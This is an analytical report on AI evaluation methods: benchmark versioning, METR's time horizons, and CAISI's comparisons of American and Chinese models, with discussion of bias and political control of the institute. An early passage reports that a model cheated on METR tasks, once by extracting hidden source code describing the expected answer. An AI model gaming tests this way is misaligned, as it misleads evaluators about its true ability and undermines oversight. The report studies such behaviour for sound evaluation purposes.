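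Evaluators should also record smaller settings, such as the prompt. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt written by Z.ai and reported that scores were 5–10% lower without it. On a saturated benchmark, that difference is larger than the gap between most leading models.

### Scoring rules and corrected tasks

Changing how an institute scores cheating can matter as much as changing the scaffold. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

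| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | — |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. Discarding the attempts that ended in cheating left no data for several long tasks, which matter most for a strong model. Counting those attempts as failures makes sense as a measure of what the model achieved within the rules. But it may understate what the model could have done honestly, since cheating on a task doesn't show whether the model could have solved it.

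METR's revisions are a useful example of how to change a test. In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of its tasks, which increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31 and changed or removed faulty ones. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models and compared the old and new trends. Since 2019, the time horizon still doubled about every 196 days, but the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The models were largely the same, so part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks, though the new figure is just inside the old estimate's interval of 129 to 211 days.

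Two months later, METR reported that correcting a statistical mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones, which changed the trend as well as the scores. Readers can check the effects of both revisions because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps versions 1.0 and 1.1 side by side, with the code and raw data.

Fixed benchmarks need the same care. OpenAI's audits found faulty tasks in two widely used coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and Epoch AI has corrected FrontierMath, its collection of difficult mathematics problems. Ho and colleagues note that errors limit the score a model can reach. Progress seems to stop as models approach that limit, then seems to jump when the errors are corrected.

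A corrected task counts as a new task when an institute links scores across editions. If the task's check used to reject good answers, its old difficulty estimate was too high, and an institute that uses it as a shared task will misjudge the new edition. Epoch's data help readers avoid this mistake because they identify an edition of FrontierMath by its date, 28 February 2025, as well as its name.

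A benchmark can change slightly while keeping the same name. CAISI's July report describes SWE-bench Verified as a set of 489 problems, but OpenAI released it with 500, and CAISI doesn't explain the difference. The effect is small in this case. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on the 489 problems and would have scored between 73.6% and 75.8% on all 500, depending on how it did on the other 11. But that range is wide enough to reverse the order of two models a point apart.

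### A maintenance procedure

An institute that runs a leaderboard could number its editions so that readers can see at once which scores belong together.

| Change | Version | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty check corrected | 2.0 becomes 2.1 | Rescore the stored answers of every model |
| Tasks added or replaced | 2.1 becomes 3.0 | Run older models on the new tasks and refit the scale |
| New scaffold, prompt or token limit | Separate series with its own label | Run some models under both conditions |
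| New models added to the fit | Same version, new date | Publish old and new values together |

A change log would describe each change, with its date and reason, and list the models whose scores moved by more than their margin of error. The institute should keep every model's full answers so it can rescore them after fixing an error in the scoring, without paying to run the models again. If the error was in a question, the institute would need to rerun the models, since they may answer the corrected question differently.

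To link scores between editions, the institute needs perhaps six to ten older models of widely varying ability. Downloadable models are the most reliable choice because the institute can keep a copy and run it years later, whereas a developer may withdraw a closed model or change it without notice. But the strongest models are usually closed, and without them the institute can't link scores at the top of the scale. It should therefore run closed models on draft questions for the next edition while those models are still available.

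Rerunning older models on a new edition of a benchmark costs money. ARC Prize spent $26,098 on Astra's best run in the Standard harness. At that price, rerunning eight older models would cost about $209,000, or 1.4% of CAISI's funding for 2026. This is probably near the upper end for a single test, because older models are often cheaper and most benchmarks need less computation than ARC-AGI-3. An institute with a dozen benchmarks would still have to budget for reruns.

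Every score should have an error bar, and the institute should say what the bar includes. It should cover the uncertainty from the questions and from repeated runs when models are ranked within one edition, and also the uncertainty from linking scores across editions when they are compared with earlier years. The institute should calculate the error bar for the gap between two models directly, because models that answered the same questions share some of the error.

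The institute should also decide in advance when to retire a benchmark, since dropping one can change which model ranks first. One possible rule is to stop using a benchmark for new models once the top three models' scores are within its margin of error of each other in two successive editions. A fixed threshold such as 95% is less reliable, because faulty questions may keep every model below it. The old results should stay in the calculation, as they do at CAISI, so that scores in the lower part of the scale still mean the same thing.

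New tasks should be ready before models can solve nearly all the old ones. METR wrote in its February 2026 progress report that even its expanded set of tasks was nearly saturated only weeks after release. Until harder tasks are available, an institute can publish a lower limit, such as "at least 12 hours", instead of a precise figure that the test can't support.

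## Checking an evaluation for national bias

An institute can keep its scores comparable for years and still use tests that suit its own country's models. CAISI is especially open to suspicion of this because it compares American and Chinese models while under instructions to promote American dominance in AI. To be neutral, it must choose tests, settings, weights and which results to publish without favouring any developer, country or policy.

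The comparisons matter because the size of the American lead affects policy arguments. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow AI development only as far as their lead over China allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

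The Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on 24 April 2026. DeepSeek's own report put the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. A week after the release, CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but found it closer to GPT-5 and about eight months behind the frontier.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains. It weighted the domains equally, and the benchmarks equally within each domain. Two benchmarks were held-out tests: PortBench, which CAISI built, and the semi-private set of abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. All the models used the same simple agent from Inspect and had the same token budgets. CAISI says it committed to the suite in advance and didn't choose benchmarks by their results.

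| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) | 32% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% | — |
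| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| Overall | CAISI's points | 1,260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

GPT-5.4 mini has no ARC-AGI-2 score because its run had technical problems, so its place in the row is blank. Copying the row without the gap will give GPT-5.4 mini the score that belongs to Opus 4.6.

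The last row comes from item response theory, which uses results on individual tasks, so readers can't recalculate it from the percentages. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek means its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. The trend chart draws on 35 models and 16 benchmarks, not just the nine in the table.

The only cyber result in the table has a weak basis, because CAISI ran DeepSeek on only some of the tasks and used the statistical model to estimate DeepSeek's score on the full set.

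### How much the choice of tests matters

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of a newsletter on open models, argue that the large gap comes from three tests: the cyber test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The table below uses the published percentages for a rough check. Its arithmetic is illustrative and is not CAISI's method. Each row shows the lead over DeepSeek in percentage points. Every row except the second averages the scores within each domain and then across domains.

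| Tests included | GPT-5.5's lead | Opus 4.6's lead |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 20 | 8 |
| All nine, with each test counted equally | 14 | 5 |
| Without the cyber test | 15 | 6 |
| Without ARC-AGI-2 | 17 | 5 |
| Without PortBench | 17 | 7 |
| Without all three | 5 | Less than 1 |

Removing any one of the three tests leaves GPT-5.5 well ahead. Removing all three cuts its lead to about 5 points and puts DeepSeek almost level with Opus 4.6, which is close to what DeepSeek claimed. Much of the disagreement between the company and the institute is therefore about whether the tests belong in the comparison.

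The smaller figure isn't neutral, though. This calculation removed the three tests because DeepSeek did badly on them, which is the kind of selection that worries CAISI's critics. The remaining six tests also leave little room for differences, since every model scored at least 87% on four of them. In the table, GPT-5.5 is ahead whichever tests are counted, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the selection.

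The estimated cyber score has only a small effect on GPT-5.5's average lead. If DeepSeek had scored 46%, the same as Opus 4.6, that lead would have fallen from 20 points to 17.

CAISI's main answer to the charge that it chose tests selectively is that it fixed the suite before seeing the results. If so, it could not have dropped tests because DeepSeek did well on them. But the evaluation doesn't cite a dated list of tests and weights that outsiders could use to confirm this.

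A commitment made in advance also doesn't stop an institute from choosing tests on which earlier Chinese models did badly. Eleven days before CAISI's evaluation, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that open-weight models were very far behind on ARC-AGI-2 but did unexpectedly well on countless other benchmarks. CAISI had good reasons to include a test of unfamiliar puzzles, but it could have expected the result.

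The commitment covered the benchmark suite but not how CAISI presented the results. One CAISI chart shows the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported next to some of CAISI's own, which the caption describes as ones "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models". CAISI therefore chose its own benchmarks for the chart by their results. The full table is in the same document, so nothing is hidden, but many readers will remember the chart rather than the table.

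### Whether the gap is widening

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI's trend chart shows a widening gap, and so do Brand and Lambert. The article adds that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and that an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap. It doesn't identify any choice in the evaluation that a political agenda would explain.

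In its text, CAISI says that the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months. This is more cautious than the chart, which suggests that the lead is growing.

A lead can also grow in points while staying the same in months. On CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999 points in February 2026 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 eleven weeks later. If American models keep improving at that speed, a Chinese developer that stays eight months behind will fall further behind in points until it reaches the same period of fast improvement. Reports should give both measures, because a government can choose points to describe the gap as growing or months to describe it as stable.

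The trend lines also depend on how they are fitted. In its July report on GLM-5.2, CAISI explains that it fits a straight line for each country to the models that beat all of that country's earlier ones, starting with OpenAI's o1. It starts there because o1 was the first leading model to reason at length before answering. That is sensible, but an institute should check whether starting a few models earlier or later changes the slopes.

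### What private tests protect and what they hide

Two of DeepSeek's three largest deficits were on CAISI's two held-out tests, 34 points on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2. On the seven public tests, averaged by domain, GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek by about 13 points.

Contamination is one possible reason, since it would raise DeepSeek's scores on the public tests but not on the private ones. When Scale AI released its chemistry benchmark with CAISI, the company's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests, so governments need questions that no model has seen.

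The same pattern appears outside CAISI's tests. *How far behind are open models* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. The group that produced it includes Håvard Tveit Ihle, who runs a private coding benchmark called WeirdML. The analysis divided each benchmark into score levels, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how much later the first open model reached each level than the first closed one. Open models were about 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones.

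But several other things could make the gap look larger on private tests. Evaluators who want to keep their questions from a Chinese developer often use another company to host its model, and the score can drop if that company sets the model up incorrectly. CAISI reduced this risk by running DeepSeek's model itself with the developer's recommended settings and by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond.

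A private test may also be less private for American models. In July, CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on servers it controlled, but sent its questions to the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. The Chinese developers therefore had no chance to see the questions, while keeping them private on the American side depended on contracts and good faith. Nothing suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic trained on PortBench. But Ihle's group warns that ARC-AGI's questions have been partly exposed through cloud services, which could inflate the scores of closed models and make the gap look too large. CAISI calls the ARC-AGI-2 set uncontaminated in one place but says elsewhere that a few third parties may have seen its tasks.

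PortBench asks a model to rewrite a program, then counts how many hidden checks the new version passes. Like other private tests, it can't be checked for mistakes by outsiders. A critic would want to know which programming languages it uses, whether the checks reject valid programs, and whether the tasks resemble work that American companies have bought as training data. CAISI said in May that it would later publish a detailed description of PortBench. That would help, but someone would still have to inspect the actual tasks.

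Outsiders can check ARC-AGI-2 a little better because ARC Prize publishes its own results. A commenter on the analysis by Ihle's group compared those results with CAISI's. Opus 4.6 scored about 69% at ARC Prize and 63% at CAISI, and GPT-5.5 scored 85% and 79%. Brand and Lambert had objected that CAISI scored this test differently from the public leaderboard, and CAISI says it reports a plain average over tasks. The difference lowered both American scores by about six points, so it doesn't look like a choice made to hurt DeepSeek. The commenter gave no official DeepSeek score.

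CAISI also used PortBench to dispute a claim by Z.ai, another Chinese developer, that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI replied that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which is private and uncontaminated. GLM-5.2 also trailed on the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified, scoring 75% against 87% for Opus 4.8. When a public and a private test agree, readers don't need to take the institute's word for the direction of the result.

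### Settings that can favour one side

Brand and Lambert object that CAISI tests every model with an agent that is little more than a loop with access to a command line, whereas developers train their models to work in richer software such as Claude Code or OpenCode. They want each model tested in the scaffold that suits it best, with its own prompts. That would probably raise the American scores too, and nobody knows whether the gap would shrink or grow. Brand thinks the true gap between open and closed models is small, while Lambert thinks it is larger.

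CAISI's token budgets were 500,000 weighted tokens for SWE-bench Verified and one million for PortBench and the cyber test. The weighted count is the sum of all the text a model writes, 23% of the distinct text it reads and 2% of everything it reads, including repeats. Equal token budgets don't account for differences in price. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a simulated attack with a limit of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Comparing models at equal cost might give a different result from CAISI's on tasks that a model can retry until it succeeds.

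Safeguards raise a similar problem. For the ability tests in its July report, CAISI used versions of the American models without system-level safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The models could still refuse by themselves. This is fair if the aim is to compare what the models can do, because a downloaded Chinese model comes without such filters. But the American scores show more cyber ability than the public can get.

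In the safeguard tests, CAISI did the reverse, testing the American models with their public filters on and the Chinese models without added filters. CAISI explains that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers gets it without added filters, and warns that results from the developers' own services might differ. The comparison is fair for judging the danger of a downloaded copy, but a company that uses GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's service may get better protection than CAISI measured.

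### The cost comparison

CAISI compared DeepSeek's costs with those of one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. It excluded the other American models because they did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. The calculation covered only tasks that both models solved. CAISI left out PortBench because its method can't yet handle the benchmark's partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because GPT-5.4 mini's run had failed.

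The two models are reasonably matched on ability, since their overall scores, 800 and 749, are within the margin of error of each other. But the price filter could exclude an American model that cost more per token, even if it used so few tokens that it was cheaper per task. CAISI could have avoided this by dropping the filter and comparing the cost of finished tasks for several models.

The choice of reference model changes the result greatly. UK AISI compared DeepSeek with Opus 4.5, a model of similar ability on its cyber tasks. On tasks that both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 and DeepSeek $0.28, about 45 times less. Both institutes found that a Chinese model was usually cheaper, but a reader would expect a modest saving from the first evaluation and a huge one from UK AISI's. The tasks also differed, and the token prices may have too, since UK AISI used those advertised at the time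 of its study.

### CAISI's other reports on Chinese models

CAISI's first report on DeepSeek, from September 2025, was harsher. CAISI said that the company's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and that their security flaws and censorship might threaten American national security. Including adoption in the comparison tends to favour companies with more customers, because adoption is not a property of the model itself. Censorship is worth testing, but a neutral test needs questions that would embarrass several governments, including the evaluator's own.

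By May 2026, the finding on cost had changed in DeepSeek's favour. An institute that only wanted to discredit Chinese models would have had little reason to include that result.

In November 2025 CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model at its release. In July 2026 it reported that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release, and that none of the 31 publicly available attacks CAISI tried hijacked the model when it worked as an agent. But GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten tasks that involved developing software exploits, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did.

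Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. A week later, the British and American institutes jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers only cyber-attacks. The institutes ran a limited selection of tests because of how the model was hosted, and Moonshot hadn't yet released the weights.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, average |
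|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Exploits that could run any code on the target (of 41) | 0 | — | 20 |
| Steps completed in a simulated network attack (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The scores to one decimal place come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench gives a model 41 known weaknesses in V8, part of the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

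A second government's involvement makes a deliberate slant less likely, though Britain and the United States are close allies and UK AISI also relies on American developers for access. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, points out that the American models in the average are unnamed. The results would be more convincing if outsiders knew which models they were. In CAISI's own report two weeks earlier, the strongest model on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview, scored 57%, so either the unnamed models were stronger or the institutes had changed the test conditions.

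GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's July report, with a standard error of 0.9 points, and 24.4% in the joint assessment, which is some evidence that the test conditions changed. Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is still informative if the institutes tested both models the same way. But comparing one model's score from the July report with another's from the joint assessment would be unreliable.

In the joint assessment, the institutes also placed Kimi K3 on CAISI's cyber trend chart using ExploitBench alone, while they placed every other model using a wider range of tasks. They disclose this and gave Kimi K3 a larger margin of error. That margin covers chance variation among tasks like those in ExploitBench, but it may not cover the possibility that the model is better at breaking into networks than at attacking a browser.

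Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world for general ability in July, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By September it had fallen to ninth because American companies had released newer models. A model can be near the top in general ability and far behind in cyber-attacks, so a headline about only one of these results will mislead readers.

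### Why the estimates of the lag differ

UK AISI also measured how far open-weight models trail the frontier, but only on cyber tasks. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ran them ten times on the same simulated network attack. In July 2026 it found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well on the short tasks as Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. On the simulated attack, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it was released. These results are a useful check on CAISI's cyber score, which was partly estimated. They support the finding that DeepSeek was clearly behind, but suggest that the size of the gap depends on the length of the task. UK AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open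 models because it did no special elicitation for them.

Several evaluators have measured GLM-5.2, so comparing their results shows how much the choice of measure matters. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) provides the figures for the Artificial Analysis index.

| Measure | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
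| CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The longest estimate is twice the shortest for the same model. CAISI's estimates are neither the longest nor the shortest, and CAISI agrees with UK AISI on the shorter cyber tasks. If CAISI's method were strongly biased against Chinese models, its cyber estimate should have been longer than UK AISI's.

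In a broader comparison in May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open model on its index and found the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. A statistical tie therefore counts as catching up. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months. An index with wider margins of error would produce more ties and a shorter lag, even if the models were the same.

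Epoch's estimate of four months and CAISI's of eight contradict each other less than they seem to. Epoch's data table had no index score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its average is based on other models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Epoch also compared open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons overlap because most leading open models are Chinese, but Alibaba and other Chinese companies keep some models closed, and Google and OpenAI have released open ones. Epoch says its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading American companies don't always release their best models.

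The measured lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test in which models judge photographs of furniture assembly.

The analysis by Ihle's group gives the longest lag, 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks. The trend since mid-2024 was almost the same when the group counted only Chinese open models. Some benchmarks hadn't tested every important model, so someone had to decide which comparisons were fair. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed American model, made the initial decisions, which is an unusual neutrality problem. The group overruled Claude in several cases, always to include a comparison Claude had left out, and published its reasons. That openness matters more than who made the initial decisions, because anyone who suspects Claude of favouring closed models can examine each one.

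A lag measured today also doesn't predict next year's. UK AISI warns that its result doesn't show whether open models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could be up to nine months, and links it to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on another's answers.

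Each of these figures is defensible for a particular purpose. UK AISI's range suits a network defender who wants to know how soon attackers will have today's AI abilities without safeguards. A company choosing a model needs results on its own kind of work. For a general claim about the two countries, "roughly four to ten months in 2026, depending on the test" is more accurate than any single number.

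### A checklist for neutrality

Readers can check whether an institute has made bias difficult, even though they can't see its motives. Four checks cover most of the problems in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Check | Good evidence | CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Prior commitment | A dated list of tests, weights and planned charts, published before the model comes out | A statement that CAISI had fixed the suite |
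| Sensitivity to weights | The lag recalculated without each test and with other reasonable weights | No such calculation |
| Replication of the developer's scores | A match on several kinds of test, including agent tests | A match on GPQA-Diamond |
| Outside audit of private tests | A named independent body that has read the tasks and run them | ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-2 itself; no outside auditor named for PortBench |

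An institute can keep its list of tests secret and still prove, at almost no expense, when it wrote the list. It can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from the document and changes if anyone alters a word, and then release the document with the results.

Testing the weights also takes little work, since it only reuses existing results. CAISI could publish the lag with each domain removed in turn and report whether it stays within a range such as six to nine months. If removing one test changed the lag from eight months to four, CAISI should mention that test in the headline.

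CAISI needs to do more replication work than it has so far. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so a matching score shows that the model was installed correctly and can answer questions, but gives little evidence about whether CAISI's agent brings out the model's ability to write software. CAISI also reproduced GLM-5.2's score on the AIME 2026 mathematics test, but that test also involves only questions and answers. A better check would be to reproduce one of the developer's agent results in the developer's own scaffold, then run the same tasks in CAISI's. The difference between the two results would show how much of the gap comes from the scaffold.

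The most valuable step would be to audit PortBench, because so much of the case against the Chinese developers' coding claims depends on it. Another member of the Network could do this without making the tasks public. Singapore or Canada would be more convincing than the UK, which has already worked with CAISI on a joint assessment. The auditor would look for faulty checks, run a few American and Chinese models, and report whether they ranked in the same order as before.

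A ranking from a Chinese state-backed evaluator would need to pass the same checks, and it could help test CAISI's ranking. If each side wrote its own private tests and the same models led on both sets, national bias in the choice of questions would be unlikely to explain the result.

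## Protecting an institute from its government and from developers

An audit of PortBench could show that CAISI's test is fair, but not that the US government would let CAISI publish results that officials disliked. If the government releases only the reports that favour domestic companies, readers will get the wrong impression even if every report is accurate, and no statistical method can correct for the missing ones. Developers can cause the same problem by deciding which models the institute may test, for how long, and what it may publish.

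### Political direction of CAISI

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI the political task of testing Chinese frontier models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. Khanna (2026), a letter from the senior Democrat on the House committee that monitors the party, quotes the instruction, which also told CAISI to publish the results "as appropriate". The plan also told federal agencies to buy language models only from developers that keep them free of "top-down ideological bias".

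In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI. Three concern security and rivalry with China. The other two are spreading AI through the US economy and shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI. A critical report on an American model could work against both aims, so CAISI's staff would have a conflict of interest even if no official interfered.

In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of CAISI and left after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic, a company it was feuding with. The administration does not appear to have given a public reason. Concern about someone from Anthropic grading Anthropic's rivals is fair, but the usual remedy is to keep that person out of the affected decisions.

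In May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also said it had renegotiated earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Action Plan. The Commerce Department then removed the announcement from its website without explanation, though copies survive elsewhere. Unnamed sources told The Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order. The Journal's story, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, adds that CAISI was still testing models internally, so the removal doesn't show that the agreements had lapsed.

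President Trump signed that order, number 14409, on 2 June. A week later the Journal, again citing unnamed sources, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government put the order into effect. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston, speaking on the record, praised Cairncross and said the administration was working closely together, but she neither confirmed nor denied the halt. The Journal also reported that some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI already did. Some of the sources may therefore have had an interest in how the story sounded.

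### What CAISI has published since

CAISI resumed publishing assessments on 17 July, 38 days after the Journal's story. It had finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 nine days before releasing the report (CAISI, 2026). Its joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July. CAISI didn't mention the halt in either announcement, and no official appears to have declared it over.

The dates alone can't prove there was a halt. CAISI published its DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation a week after the model's release. It took 31 days to publish the one for GLM-5.2, but it spent 22 of them on the assessment itself.

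CAISI still publishes advice on testing but seems to have again stopped publishing its own test results. Its last model assessment appears to date from July. An Associated Press story of 8 November, carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, which is too broad if "research" includes guidance. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* dates CAISI's incident-response practices, written with two security agencies, to 16 October, and NIST's draft on uplift studies came out on 24 November.

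Both July assessments covered Chinese models, so they don't show that CAISI is free to publish a damaging report on an American one. They also drew a complaint from Khanna, who objected that CAISI no longer published findings on censorship and propaganda, as it had in its 2025 report on DeepSeek. CAISI's key findings on GLM-5.2 cover abilities, safeguards and security but not censorship. The words "as appropriate" in the Action Plan let CAISI choose whether to publish such findings, but outsiders can't tell whether it stopped running the test or ran it and withheld the result. Khanna asked the Commerce Department to explain by 1 September, and it doesn't appear to have published a reply.

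CAISI has also had no permanent head since July, when Chris Fall, Burns's successor, left after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official indicated everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. Khanna, citing press reports, wrote that the White House had ousted Fall. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, is also CAISI's acting head.

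In the largest change since September, officials at CAISI were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two unnamed former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others think the move could bring CAISI more prominence and money. The White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISI and pointed instead to its new Super Intelligence Force and a planned report on risks. Outsiders can't easily check the informal arrangement because no published terms show whether White House staff see findings before publication or may change them.

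### The case for secrecy

The administration hasn't defended the halt in detail, but the secret benchmark in the June order suggests its reasoning. Budd (2026), a letter from a Republican senator to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, notes that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. An intelligence agency can test a model against weaknesses it can't reveal, and a detailed public report could show attackers which model to use.

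Budd accepts much of this. He calls the NSA's expertise critical and warns that foreign states could steal American technology or poison the data that models learn from. But he still asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

The security argument justifies withholding exploits, test materials and some cyber scores, but not stopping every assessment, since an overall score or a result in mathematics is of little use to an attacker. The July releases show that officials don't treat all cyber results as secret. Four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to let anyone download Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI announced that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to develop exploits. The warning was useful to defenders, though attackers could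 read it too. Officials would need to explain why the benefit to defenders never outweighs the risk of publishing a result about an American model.

If standards are secret, developers also can't prepare for them or easily tell a technical objection from a political one. In August five Democratic senators complained of "opaque standards" for judging whether a model threatens national security (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

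### Whether anyone can measure ideological neutrality

The draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA) covers "unsolicited ideological content". Its aim is reasonable in simple cases, such as when an official asks for a summary of a housing rule and doesn't want a political opinion. But to enforce the clause, someone has to decide which sentences are ideological and whether the user asked for them.

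Suppose GSA asks a model 200 ordinary work questions. A panel of conservatives and a panel of progressives each flag the answers they think contain unsolicited ideology. The conservatives flag 30 answers and the progressives flag 12, with 6 answers flagged by both. GSA has set a limit of 5%.

| Rule for counting an answer | Answers counted | Rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative panel flagged it | 30 | 15% | Fails |
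| Progressive panel flagged it | 12 | 6% | Fails |
| Either panel flagged it | 36 | 18% | Fails |
| Both panels flagged it | 6 | 3% | Passes |

The model gave the same answers in every row. A larger sample would make each rate more precise but would not show which rule is right. A government that employed only one panel could get the result it preferred.

Paired requests avoid some of this difficulty. A tester asks the model to write the best case for a tax cut and the best case against it, then checks whether it refused one, shortened one or added warnings to only one. People with opposing politics can agree on the results of those checks. But the method works only where treating both sides equally is correct. If a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, an answer that gives both sides equal support is wrong. Someone has to decide which questions are settled, and a government with a stake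 in the answers shouldn't decide alone.

GSA could therefore measure whether a model treats both sides evenly, but not whether it is neutral in general. A fair version of the clause would count only passages that reviewers from both sides flag, and GSA would publish the questions, the reviewers' affiliations and how often they disagreed. GSA should also keep this work away from CAISI. If CAISI graded models for ideology on behalf of an administration, people would have more reason to doubt its cyber and biology results as well. The UK government avoided this problem by keeping bias and freedom of speech out of UK AISI's remit, but as a result UK AISI doesn't test for discrimination either.

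### What developers control

CAISI can't demand a model from an American company. The developer decides when testing starts, which version the testers get and how much they can see. Suppose a developer hands over a model five working days before its release. If setting up takes one day and writing up takes another, the testers have three days to tune prompts, run long tasks and read the logs. Any dangerous ability they find is real, but finding none is much weaker evidence than it would be after a month of testing. Reports should therefore state how long the testers had with the model.

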